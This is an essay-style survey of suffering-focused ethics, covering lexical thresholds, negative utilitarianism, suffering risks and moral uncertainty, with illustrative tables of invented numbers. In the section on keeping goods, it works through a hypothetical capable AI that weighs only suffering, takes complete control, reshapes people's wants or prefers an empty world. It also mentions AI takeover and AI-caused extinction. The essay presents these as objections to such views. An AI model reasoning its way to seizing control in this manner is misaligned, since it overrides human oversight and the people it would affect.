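Vinding once believed the reverse, that an absence of sentient life would be tragic. He explains in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) that he was trying to be consistent. He reasoned that if death is bad because it reduces the amount of happy life, then never starting a happy life should be just as bad. He has since given up the view. The inference fails if death is instead bad because it takes something from a person who already exists. That was also the objection to dividing births by deaths when judging the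 car-seat laws.

### What a unit of suffering is

Ord doubts that giving suffering extra weight makes sense, because neither suffering nor happiness comes in natural units. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other by definition, so suffering can't have extra weight.

In a short video, Benthamite proposes a way round this. One unit of happiness is that of the happiest possible brain made from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is that of the same number of particles arranged to suffer as much as possible. It's then meaningful to say that one unit of suffering outweighs one unit of happiness. But this scale doesn't separate the two views, because a classical utilitarian could agree with that claim if the suffering brain's experience is simply more intense than the happy brain's.

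Ord thinks the only workable scale for comparing happiness and suffering is how much each adds to or subtracts from a person's wellbeing. He uses that scale in what he considers the main argument against every version of the view that suffering counts for more. Suppose everybody would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, perhaps by training for a race, and would be better off for it. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, the view implies that this trade makes the world worse and that we should stop people from making it, even when it affects nobody else.

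A defender of giving suffering extra weight can avoid this objection by applying the weight between people and not within a life. The defender first combines the runner's sore legs and her joy at the finish into one figure for how well her life goes, and applies extra weight only if that figure is below zero. Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure fits this version. The objection is strong against anyone who adds up separate moments of pain, but much weaker against anyone who compares whole lives. However, this version gives no extra weight to torture in a life that is good overall.

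### Torture and other people's happiness

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return. Many readers side with those who leave, but this may not mean they believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the child's suffering.

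The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The weight of suffering* (2022), thinks a better explanation is that those who walk away are refusing to take part in the wrong of using an innocent person for their own benefit. They can't be trying to improve the outcome, because leaving does nothing for the child. He therefore changes the case so that the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. Then he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld, discussing an older case by William James, says his own judgement stays the same after a similar change.

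Intuitions don't settle how much weight suffering should get, but an observation by Ord offers one more test. He notes that people would still be uneasy about building a utopia on forced suffering even if it contained less suffering than the alternative. Someone who cared only about the amount of suffering would have no reason for that unease.

Mogensen gives a separate argument for a threshold, which doesn't require us to compare torture with bliss directly. The argument has three premises, the last of which combines several technical assumptions.

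1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. Whatever happy lives we add to the world, the addition is bad overall if enough lives that are not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only just below zero.
3. We can rank any two populations, the rankings are consistent with one another, and people who are the same in both populations make no difference.

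It follows that adding a single tortured life makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it.

The proof begins by supposing that one tortured life is no worse than some number of barely bad lives, such as a million. Two tortured lives are then no worse than two million barely bad lives, and ten billion tortured lives are no worse than ten billion times a million barely bad lives. That contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. By the second premise, enough barely bad lives cancel the value of any happy population. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so it cancels that value as well.

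Since the argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Dropping the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps very little, because it still follows that nothing could compensate for ten billion tortured lives. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, so ten billion would be one in a billion billion of them.

Rejecting the first premise is easier for some people. If they also think that any two populations can be ranked, they must then accept that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are no worse than some enormous number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Many philosophers find this repugnant, but Mogensen cites three who say they don't see why it is.

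One can reject the second premise by scoring each life with two numbers. The first covers what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers trivial pleasures and pains. We compare totals on the first number and use the second only to break ties. One life at (1, 0) and a million at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000), which still ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). This gives certain goods lexical priority over minor suffering, the reverse of the rule that locks the playground gate to prevent harm.

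The second premise may matter a great deal, because most sentient creatures are animals with short lives. The United States raises nearly nine billion chickens a year for meat. Knutsson quotes two experts who rated such lives on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave them 3, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare expert, gave them −8. If the true value is slightly below zero and the second premise holds, the chickens' lives could together outweigh every happy human life. Without that premise, the best human lives might still outweigh the chickens' lives. If Shields is right, the chickens' lives are far below zero rather than slightly below it.

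Mogensen shows that people who dismiss the threshold as fanatical have to deny something else that many of them believe, though he doesn't recommend accepting the threshold.

### Small steps from agony to a pinprick

Ord argues against thresholds by imagining a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from its neighbours. If each pain is a finite number of times worse than the next one down, agony is a finite number of times worse than a pinprick. With a hundred steps, each making the pain 1.5 times as bad, one case of agony is as bad as about 4 × 10¹⁷ pinpricks.

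The argument then works back up from pinpricks to the agony. If a happy year makes up for a pinprick, then about 4 × 10¹⁷ happy years, or something equally valuable, should make up for the agony. A believer in thresholds has to put a break somewhere, whether between two almost identical pains, between some number of pinpricks and one more, or at a point beyond which no amount of extra happiness could improve the world even slightly. Ord finds all three very unintuitive, but concedes that they aren't as bad as what follows from the stricter views.

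Vinding has argued that extreme suffering can take priority without any abrupt break on the scale of intensity. One could construct such a view by supposing that each additional sufferer adds less to the total. The first person with a pain of a given intensity adds half of a maximum, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The maximum is 1.5 times higher at each step up in intensity.

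If pain at one intensity can count for at most 1, however many people have it, three people with that pain count for 0.875. One person with pain a step more intense counts for 0.75, so the three milder pains are worse together, and enough people at one intensity can outweigh one person at the next. But one person two steps higher counts for 1.125, which is more than any number of people at the original intensity. Over a hundred steps, no number of people at the lowest intensity comes close to counting as much as one person at the highest.

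So the argument from small steps doesn't refute every view on which some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. But on the views that survive, how much your toothache matters depends on how many strangers have toothaches, which conflicts with the last part of Mogensen's third premise. Derek Parfit ridiculed a similar dependence by remarking that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. The value of happiness would also need a maximum, since otherwise enough happiness would make up for any finite total of suffering.

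### The debate over offsetting

In 2025, the dispute about thresholds revived online as a debate over whether happiness can always "offset" suffering. Defenders of a threshold asked people to imagine a perfectly informed and perfectly selfish being who will live through every life in the world, one after another. On utilitarian assumptions, whatever is best for this being is best overall. If no amount of bliss afterwards would lead it to accept seventy years of the worst possible torture, then some suffering can't be offset.

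The weak point is our guess about what the being would choose. Most of us would refuse a billion years of bliss as confidently as a million, which suggests that we aren't really taking in the numbers. Ord likewise distrusts intuitions about Auschwitz because the suffering of a million people feels much like that of a billion to someone thinking about it. Comfortable people may also fail to grasp what torture is like. Both failures are likely, and they bias our guess in opposite directions.

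*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* grants that refusing the torture is intuitive, then presents a dilemma. Suppose first that the threshold is a level of intensity. It's then better for a billion people to suffer just below it than for one person to suffer just above it. On this view, if a mugger threatens to torture one person unless we hurt a million others slightly less badly, we should comply, and keep complying each time he demands that we hurt ten more.

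The threshold could instead be a total amount of pain, which many smaller pains can reach together. Then, when the world is right at the limit, sparing someone the pain of stepping on a Lego brick matters more than giving millions of people the greatest joy imaginable. Whether an ice cream is worth a poke with a paper clip could also depend on whether someone broke a leg ten thousand years ago, since that pain may count towards the total.

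A commenter on the same essay objects that it begs the question, since people who believe in a threshold deny that the billion milder cases contain more suffering. The commenter also claims that pain just below the threshold would feel extremely different from pain above it, and compares this to subtracting a third from 1, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, which never reaches 0.2.

The arithmetic is right, because the subtractions add up to only a half. But those steps shrink towards nothing, whereas each of Ord's is just large enough to notice, and a limited number of them lead from agony to a pinprick. The reply works only if there is a real gap in how pain can feel. Pain can certainly rise steeply, as when bath water goes from pleasant to unbearable within a few degrees, but a steep rise can still pass through every intensity in between.

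Another suggestion was that the price of suffering rises ever faster as it nears the threshold. If the threshold is at an intensity of 10, the happiness needed to offset a pain of intensity s could be, for example,

happiness needed = s / (1 − s/10)

It then takes 10 units of happiness to outweigh a pain of 5, 90 to outweigh a pain of 9, and 9,990 to outweigh a pain of 9.99. The amount required no longer jumps from something modest to infinity, although a pain of 9.99 and a pain of 10 might still feel almost the same. On this view, we should inflict a pain of 9.99 on a trillion people to reduce one other person's pain from 10 to 9.99. After thinking about cases like this, one prominent defender of the threshold said he had moved noticeably, though not all the way, towards believing he was wrong.

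If no amount of happiness makes up for torture, it's natural to conclude that none makes up for a one in a trillion chance of torture either. But nearly every choice slightly changes somebody's chance of a terrible fate. To choose between chocolate and vanilla, we would first have to work out which flavour carried the smaller chance, and consider taste only if the chances were exactly equal. Some defenders of this view accept that tiny risks take priority. Mogensen sets the objection aside because it applies to lexical rankings in general, including his own first premise.

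Giving suffering a very high but finite weight avoids most of these problems. One could hold that it takes trillions of years of bliss to offset one second of the most severe headache. In practice, this would lead to nearly the same priorities as a threshold, but an ice cream could still be worth a small enough risk of such pain.

### The pinprick

Strict lexical priority has no threshold, so preventing even the smallest pain takes precedence over any amount of happiness. Ord imagines a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, where one inhabitant pricks her thumb on a rose. For her, the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. If we could prevent the prick only by reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes, lexical priority would oblige us to do it, even though she would lose as much as everyone else.

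If only suffering counts, we don't even need the rose. A painless change from the utopia to muzak and potatoes would be neither better nor worse, so we could decide whether to make it by tossing a coin. Ord calls both views devastatingly callous.

Knutsson gives a practical answer and a more radical one. The practical answer is that any effort to make people happier could have gone into preventing severe suffering instead. Happier people also tend to suffer less, so there is usually reason to protect their happiness anyway. Both points are true, but they don't resolve Ord's rose example, because Ord stipulates exactly what each choice does.

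The radical answer is that there is no positive wellbeing to lose. Knutsson finds nothing in his own experience that he would place above neutral. At a spa he might call himself comfortable, meaning that the usual discomforts are missing. After a major achievement, he has mainly felt relief. If the radical answer is right, people in the utopia would lose nothing good for its own sake, and the change would be bad only if it made them suffer.

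If this were true, it would answer the objection, but it rests heavily on one man's introspection, and many people report joys that seem to them to be more than relief. Knutsson doesn't claim they are mistaken about what they feel. He thinks the disagreement is partly about what to call an experience, and says he isn't sure anything more can settle it.

In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious defines suffering as distress at a threat to something one cares about, and argues that suffering in this sense has no special moral significance, even in medicine. His conclusion depends on that definition, which fits despair at a diagnosis better than it fits the pain of a burn.

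### Destroying the world

Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever leaves the least suffering. The best-known objection is that anyone able to kill everybody painlessly would then be obliged to do it, which would be monstrous, so the theory must be false. The objection is usually dated to 1958, when R. N. Smart published it in English in the paper that gave negative utilitarianism its name. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised it in 1955 against his own theory, in which no good can counterbalance certain evils. Russell and Norvig make the same argument with a computer in place of the murderer.

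Knutsson doesn't deny that the theory has this implication. He argues that classical utilitarians can't fairly object to it, because their own theory implies that someone should kill everyone on Earth, however good life already is, if new beings with a slightly larger total of wellbeing would take our place. Suppose a paradise with 100 units of happiness and no suffering could be replaced by a world with 150 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. The classical total would rise from 100 to 110, so on the classical view the inhabitants should be killed. Someone who counts only suffering would leave them alone, because the replacement would add suffering.

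The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that even Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a paper against negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the two. This is convincing as a comparison of the two theories.

It's less clear which killing would be worse. Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds, and gives the examples of putting down an injured animal and shooting an attacker who is about to harm people. Killing to create more happiness seems to him much harder to excuse. However, his examples differ from killing a contented woman to prevent a stranger's future pain, because the injured animal is better off for its death and the attacker is himself the danger.

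The comparison also doesn't help anyone who rejects both theories, such as someone who believes there is a duty not to kill, whatever the totals. Mogensen makes the related point that thresholds rank outcomes but don't by themselves determine what anyone should do. Someone could think an empty world better than ours and still have strong reasons to preserve humanity. An agent that simply chooses the top-ranked option has no such reasons unless somebody has added them.

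Ord makes the objection on a smaller scale. If the average life contains more bad than good, as many negative utilitarians believe, then dying early is good for people, apart from the effects on others, and the best health service would be the one that saved the fewest lives.

Negative utilitarians usually answer that violence would fail in practice. Killing all humans would leave wild animals suffering, with nobody to help them, and intelligent life might evolve again. Knutsson adds that an AI that wiped out humanity might create far more sentient beings as it spread through space. He also notes that anyone with unusual values does better by cooperating with others than by fighting them. These are good reasons for any person alive today to avoid violence, but they all depend on what the person choosing can do.

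### Keeping goods for the sake of less suffering

The most detailed defence of ordinary goods under the strictest view also relies on their practical effects. In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) assumes that only suffering matters in itself, but argues that autonomy, friendship, learning and enjoyment keep most of their importance because they reduce suffering.

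Autonomy is his most developed case. People usually manage their own affairs better than others would, and they suffer when someone else takes control. Rulers who claim to know better have often abused their power, and force provokes a backlash. Free people can also speak up when something is going wrong. The best general rule is therefore to respect autonomy, including the freedom to make mistakes, and to restrict particular harmful acts.

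Enjoyment protects people from burnout, which can take years to recover from. Someone who wants to spend decades helping others needs rest and pleasure, and learns many useful skills without aiming to. Different cultures preserve different ways of coping with pain, and people in one culture may notice mistakes made in another. Ajantaival warns against thinking of such things as mere tools, since their effects can do far more good than anyone realises.

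This is persuasive as advice to a person. It also corrects a common caricature, because a human who cared only about suffering would still have good reason to keep promises, see friends and leave other people free.

Most of these reasons, though, concern the limits of whoever is acting, so they can fail when the agent is capable enough. Suppose an agent can either help people while leaving them free, after which 20 units of suffering remain, or take complete control, which removes all suffering if it works and causes 500 units if it fails. Taking control leaves less suffering on average whenever the chance of failure is below 4 per cent. A human government would fail much more often than that, but a sufficiently capable AI might not.

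The other reasons weaken in a similar way. A backlash is no threat to an agent that nobody can resist. If people suffer from losing their freedom, the agent could change them so that they no longer want freedom. Nobody needs rest to help others if the agent does all the helping. In the care service example, the old man's chess partner is useful because he notices when his friend is ill, and a sensor might do that more reliably.

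An agent that gave weight only to suffering would have no preference between a world of people who never suffer and a world with nobody in it. Even a slight chance that one of those people would someday have a headache would make it prefer the empty world.

Some reasons for an agent to spare people would still apply if it became more powerful. The agent might meet others as strong as itself and need their cooperation, or it might be uncertain whether its plan would really reduce suffering. A civilisation that cares about suffering might be worth keeping if it could prevent worse things elsewhere in the universe. These considerations could protect people for a very long time, but only while such conditions held, and the protection would depend more on how useful people were than on how happy they were.

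Ajantaival limits the claim to practice and points out that most suffering-focused views also allow other things to matter in themselves. Someone who holds one of these broader views can tell the agent that the chess games are worth keeping even after the sensor arrives, but they then have to say how much suffering the games are worth.

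## Ranking suffering risks against other aims

Two people can agree that suffering deserves ten times the weight of happiness and still disagree about whether to work on preventing extinction or on reducing suffering risks. One may expect the future to be wonderful if humanity survives, while the other may expect it to be cruel. Lukas Gloor, who wrote about suffering risks with Kaj Sotala, calls values upside-focused if, given the facts, they mainly recommend making very good futures more likely, and downside-focused if they mainly recommend making very bad futures less likely.

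The same ethics can therefore be upside-focused or downside-focused. A classical utilitarian is upside-focused if she thinks it is easier to bring about vast happiness than to prevent vast suffering. If new evidence persuaded her of the reverse, she would become downside-focused without changing her ethics.

Gloor illustrates the difference with four futures of equal length. In the first, life on Earth goes on as it is now. In the second, Earth becomes a small paradise. The last two spread across the galaxies, one as an enormous paradise and the other as a population in misery. People with upside-focused values care most about the gap between the enormous paradise and the other three futures, so even the small paradise disappoints them. People with downside-focused values care most about the gap between the galaxies of misery and the other three. Suppose the first and last futures each have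 a 10 per cent chance. Turning life as it is now into paradise, with certainty, would remove the suffering of one planet. Cutting the chance of galactic misery by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering on average. Gloor therefore thinks downside-focused people should hope for utopia but put their own effort into avoiding the worst outcomes.

He counts a view as clearly downside-focused if, on that view, reducing extreme suffering is perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, whether a view is downside-focused depends on details. People who see little value in creating additional happy people usually have downside-focused views too. An exception would be someone who cares only about people already alive, but thinks they could soon have immensely long and happy lives.

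### Two programmes

This comparison is the report's own, and its numbers are invented. A good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a suffering catastrophe −K. K is the ratio of the catastrophe's suffering to a good future's happiness, multiplied by a penalty weight for how heavily suffering counts. If the ratio is 5 and the weight is 3, K is 15.

Programme A moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from extinction to a good future, which is worth 0.001 × 1. Programme B moves 0.01 percentage points from catastrophe to extinction, which is worth 0.0001 × K. B is better if K exceeds 10.

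Some of the futures A saves could be catastrophes, and B could prevent some good futures along with the bad ones. The table gives values in thousandths of a good future.

| K | A | A, if 1% of the futures it saves are catastrophes | B | B, if it also turns 0.02 points of good future into extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 1 |
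| 100 | 1 | −0.01 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −9.01 | 100 | 99.8 |

B, with its side effect, beats the original A only if K is above 12. A, with its own side effect, does more harm than good if K is above 99. Someone whose K is 50 would therefore prefer B but still be glad that other people were working on A.

The threshold of 10 is the ratio between the two shifts in probability. If B could move only 0.001 points, K would have to exceed 100. A person whose K is 50 would then be funding the wrong programme, even if they had no doubts about ethics.

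### How likely, and how preventable

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, possibly on a vast scale. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Daniel argued in 2017 that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Different definitions may explain some of this gap, since a mostly happy future can still contain more suffering than all of Earth's history.

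The main reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants enormous suffering. But nobody wanted the suffering in factory farms either, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, about 70 billion land animals a year were being killed for meat by 2020. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* adds that catastrophic suffering could come about in many independent ways. Ten independent routes, each with a 0.2 per cent chance, would give a combined chance of about 2 per cent. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole category because each route sounds far-fetched, although a writer can always raise the total by imagining more routes.

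Gloor points out that wars and famines may follow a power law, in which a few events cause most of the damage. If so, a long stretch without the very worst event is weak evidence of how likely it is. He also guesses that a realistic near-utopia is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which humanity's descendants settle space and achieve far less happiness. He thinks futures of almost unrelieved misery are also very rare, because most bad futures would have some happiness.

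Surveys don't establish whether the 1 per cent in programme A is ten times too high or ten times too low. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that machine-learning researchers in 2022 gave an average probability of 14 per cent, and a median of 5 per cent, to AI having extremely bad long-run effects, but the question did not separate extinction from anything worse.

80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing suffering risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. But the Center on Long-Term Risk cautions that other people may be doing useful work under other names. For example, less political polarisation might reduce suffering risks, and plenty of people already work on that because they want better government.

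The effect of this work is harder to judge. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes from AI may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling it. Malevolent human leaders may also be easier to predict than machines. A sceptic can object that nobody knows how today's actions will affect the distant future. The Center replies that we can look for states that the world could enter soon and then stay in for a very long time, such as rule by an AI with fixed goals. We would then have to predict events only up to that point. But we would still need to know which of these states leads to more suffering, and nobody can check a claim like programme B's 0.01 points. 80,000 Hours ranks suffering risks below its top priorities partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on them.

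### What people say they would trade

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied how Americans weigh suffering against happiness. Participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love, while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. The researchers asked them what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

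Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love, so in a later study the researchers used mild feelings. They specified that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, so that an hour of each would leave anyone in that world exactly neutral. The average answer fell to about 62 per cent, or 1.6 to 1. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants chose either 50 or 51.

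Another of the studies gives the best reason to doubt that these figures are exchange rates. Participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column shows the answers someone would give if they weighted equal distances on the scale equally, assuming "extremely" means 100 and "mildly" means 1.

| People in the world | Average answer: share who must be happy | Equal weight |
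|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

Taken literally, the second answer implies that a unit of suffering counts about a twentieth as much as a unit of happiness, and the third implies that it counts about 160 times as much. Participants were more likely thinking about what share of people ought to be happy in a decent world, and adjusting that share a little for intensity.

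Caviola and colleagues also asked participants to rate the effect of adding one person to a world of a million people who feel neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. The two scores are about equally far from 4, so these ratings show no sign that participants gave extra weight to suffering.

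Two experts assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, and David Reinstein summarises their comments. One, Stijn Bruers, thinks the wording may have produced the extra weight. Participants had to say when a world becomes positive overall, and someone may want a comfortable margin of happy people before saying so. Asked instead when a world becomes negative, the same person might have wanted a margin of unhappy people. The other evaluator objected to phrases like "people believe" when participants disagreed so much. If half of a group answers 50 per cent and the other half 99, the average is close to 75, or three to one, even though nobody thinks that is the right rate.

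*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* suggests asking people for a number instead of a percentage. The question is how many people would have to live in utopia alongside 100 people in extreme suffering for the world to be worth creating. People can then answer a million as easily as 300, though according to the essay, their answers will depend on the exact wording.

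Writers have nevertheless relied heavily on the existing figures. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total is then negative. That result depends on which life-satisfaction score counts as neutral. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that popular opinion already favours preventing futures full of miserable people.

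A rate of three to one would not by itself lead to that priority. In the comparison of the two programmes, it gives a K of only 3 if the catastrophe contains as much suffering as the good future contains happiness. The argument is stronger on a view that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes as common, in which each additional miserable life is as bad as the last but additional happy lives matter less and less. Suppose that N miserable lives count as N but N happy lives count only as the square root of N. K is then 10 for a population of 100 and a million for a population of a trillion. This difference in how lives are counted could therefore decide priorities for a galaxy even though it hardly matters in a village, but only if we can trust intuitions formed in small communities when we apply them to such large populations.

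### Is suffering simpler than happiness?

Many people think the best lives need several things at once, such as love, discovery and real contact with others, while extreme pain seems to need none of these. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that a truly good future requires many conditions at once but a huge increase in suffering requires few, which might make the suffering easier to prevent.

The same idea affects the size of K. If a woman is alone in a simulated world, surrounded by characters who only seem to be her friends, her life is much poorer than she thinks by the standards of someone who values real friendship. But if those characters were hurting her, the fact that they aren't real would not make her agony any less bad. A good life may therefore take more computing power than a miserable one. If it takes ten times as much, the same computers could run ten times as many miserable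 lives as good ones, and K would be ten times higher even at equal weights.

A terrible future can be simpler than a good one because pain alone is enough to make it terrible. This holds even though every complex good has an equally complex opposite, as friendship has betrayal. The asymmetry disappears if simple bliss is also enough to make a future good, as some people believe.

A more serious problem is that the argument compares the best and worst possible futures, while programmes A and B depend on the likely ones. Burning a library is much easier than filling one, but most libraries are still standing because people want them. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that agents generally seek happiness and try to avoid suffering. The simplicity of suffering may be a good reason to expect a high K, but it is little evidence of how probable a catastrophe is.

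### Removing the suffering or the future

Suppose a future contains 99 happy people for every person who suffers, and the happiness and suffering are equally intense. Targeted prevention would cure those who suffer, while blunt prevention would stop the whole future from happening. If each happy person counts as 1 and each suffering person as −λ, where λ is the penalty weight, the future is worth 99 − λ per 100 people. The cure raises this to 100.

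| λ | Gain from curing the one who suffers | Gain from preventing the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −98 |
| 3 | 4 | −96 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 |

The cure is an improvement at every weight, including zero, while preventing the future is an improvement only at weights above 99. Preventing the future would also leave nothing for anyone who values knowledge, beauty or the survival of humanity. Gloor therefore expects nearly all value systems to support targeted prevention and only a few to support the blunt kind. Even with the cure, people who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer might object to sparing them, and people who value untouched nature might object to rescuing wild animals from it.

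Programme B replaces a catastrophe with extinction. If it could instead replace the same 0.01 percentage points of catastrophe risk with a good future, it would be worth 0.0001 × (K + 1), and anyone with K above zero would welcome it. Surrogate goals aim for this kind of precision by changing what an extortionist threatens while leaving the rest of the future alone.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for making AI do what its users want probably also make it more useful to somebody who wants to rule the world. A programme that prevents an AI takeover could therefore contribute to a permanent dictatorship. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance would help in either case.

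Preventing extinction can also increase or reduce suffering risks, depending on what would have caused the extinction. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle space and create suffering there, so preventing this could reduce both risks. A pandemic or nuclear war would leave no such AI behind, so preventing one could increase suffering risks by keeping space settlement possible. But Gloor thinks survivors would probably rebuild, and estimates a roughly 80 to 93 per cent chance that such a disaster would only delay space settlement.

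The effect on suffering risks then depends on whether the rebuilt civilisation would be crueller than ours. If the chance of rebuilding is 90 per cent, preventing the disaster reduces suffering risks as long as the second civilisation would be at least 11 per cent more likely than ours to cause a catastrophe, for example 1.11 per cent instead of 1. Gloor suspects the second attempt would go worse, but still leans towards thinking, without much confidence, that preventing such disasters slightly increases suffering risks on balance. Nobody can estimate a difference as small as 11 per cent in a civilisation that doesn't exist, so it would be unwise to act on that leaning. Gloor says that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to prevent suffering.

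### Acting on several moral views at once

Few people are certain of their K. The obvious method is to average over the possible values, as we would with uncertain facts. Suppose you give 95 per cent credence to a view on which K is 1 and 5 per cent to a view on which K is a million. The average is about 50,000, so your decisions depend almost entirely on a view you think is very unlikely. The problem is worse with lexical priority, which has no finite K, so any credence in it above zero outweighs every view with a finite K.

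This apparent argument for caution depends partly on the choice of units. The calculation assigns a good future a value of 1 on both views. We could just as well assign the catastrophe a value of −1 on both, since neither view determines which scale to use. A good future is then worth a millionth on the second view, the averages are 0.95 for the good future and −1 for the catastrophe, and K is about 1.05.

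Other views give overriding weight to preserving the future. Gloor mentions views on which it matters above all that conscious life continues, almost regardless of how it feels. Someone with a little credence in both such a view and lexical priority for suffering would have infinite reason to preserve the future and infinite reason to end it, and the sum is undefined. Gloor thinks that following whichever view assigns the highest stakes would in practice favour upside-focused views, because their proponents can always point to more possible people.

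One alternative is to rescale each view's values before adding them up. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in his 2014 thesis that each view's values should have the same variance across the options, so that larger numbers alone don't give a view more influence. Another alternative is an imaginary moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Five delegates out of a hundred have five votes however strongly they feel, but they can still achieve something by trading away their votes on questions they care less about. The decision could depend, though, on the voting system and on what happens if talks fail.

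Some people conclude from moral uncertainty that humanity should survive first and settle ethics later. If our descendants decide that suffering matters most, they can act on it then. Gloor objects that this works only if thoughtful and compassionate people control the future, and they would avoid most catastrophes anyway. The futures to worry about are those in which such people have lost control, either to an AI or to rivals who settled distant stars before anyone had finished reflecting. He grants that survival keeps some options open, since later generations will know more than we do and might find risks nobody has thought of. This is a sensible reason to value survival, but it doesn't justify leaving suffering risks to people who may never get the chance to deal with them.

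### Compromise between people

Bargaining also makes sense between people who are each quite sure of their values. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one group lobbying a government against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money.

Suppose an upside-focused donor with a K of 1 and a downside-focused donor with a K of 1,000 each control half of a budget. The whole budget would pay for either programme A or programme B, with the side effects described earlier, and half the money achieves half as much. The donors could also fund a joint programme, perhaps AI safety research with special attention to the worst failures. Assume that this programme moves 0.06 points from extinction to survival and 0.006 points from catastrophe to a good future. As before, 1 per cent of the futures it saves from extinction are catastrophes. Values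 are again in thousandths of a good future, and the numbers are invented.

| Use of the budget | Upside-focused donor | Downside-focused donor |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.98 | −9.0 |
| All on B | −0.1 | 99.8 |
| Half on each | 0.44 | 45.4 |
| Joint programme | 0.71 | 54.7 |

Both donors do better by funding the joint programme than by acting separately, even though it is only about 60 per cent as good as A at preventing extinction and about 60 per cent as good as B at preventing catastrophes. Much of the gain comes from the donors not working against each other. If the joint programme were only a third as good as the specialised ones, both would do better to split the money.

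Gloor's candidates for such common ground include AI policy, AI safety work that guards against the worst failures, international cooperation, and greater concern for the suffering of animals and other non-human minds. He also has an argument for compromise that goes beyond trade. If people tend to settle into one of a few moral views after long reflection, they could agree in advance to support whatever is good for all of those views, weighted by how many people would end up holding each. This would spare them both the reflection and the conflict. But it requires a reasonable estimate of where people would end up, and the survey evidence isn't nearly good enough to provide one.

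### Survival or a better future

In March 2025, an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, held a debate week on whether to reduce extinction risk or improve the future in other ways. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested that participants discuss whether any way of improving the future has moral support as wide as preventing extinction does. Targeted prevention of suffering is a plausible candidate.

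That August, MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argued that making the future flourish is in the same ballpark of priority as making sure there is one. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a model with two factors:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × average value if we survive

*Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* quotes an example in which the chance of surviving is 80 per cent and a surviving future achieves 10 per cent of the best feasible value, giving a product of 0.08. Certain survival would raise the product to 0.10, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk to survival. MacAskill acknowledges that it is much less clear how anyone could raise that value, and considers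 this the best argument against his position.

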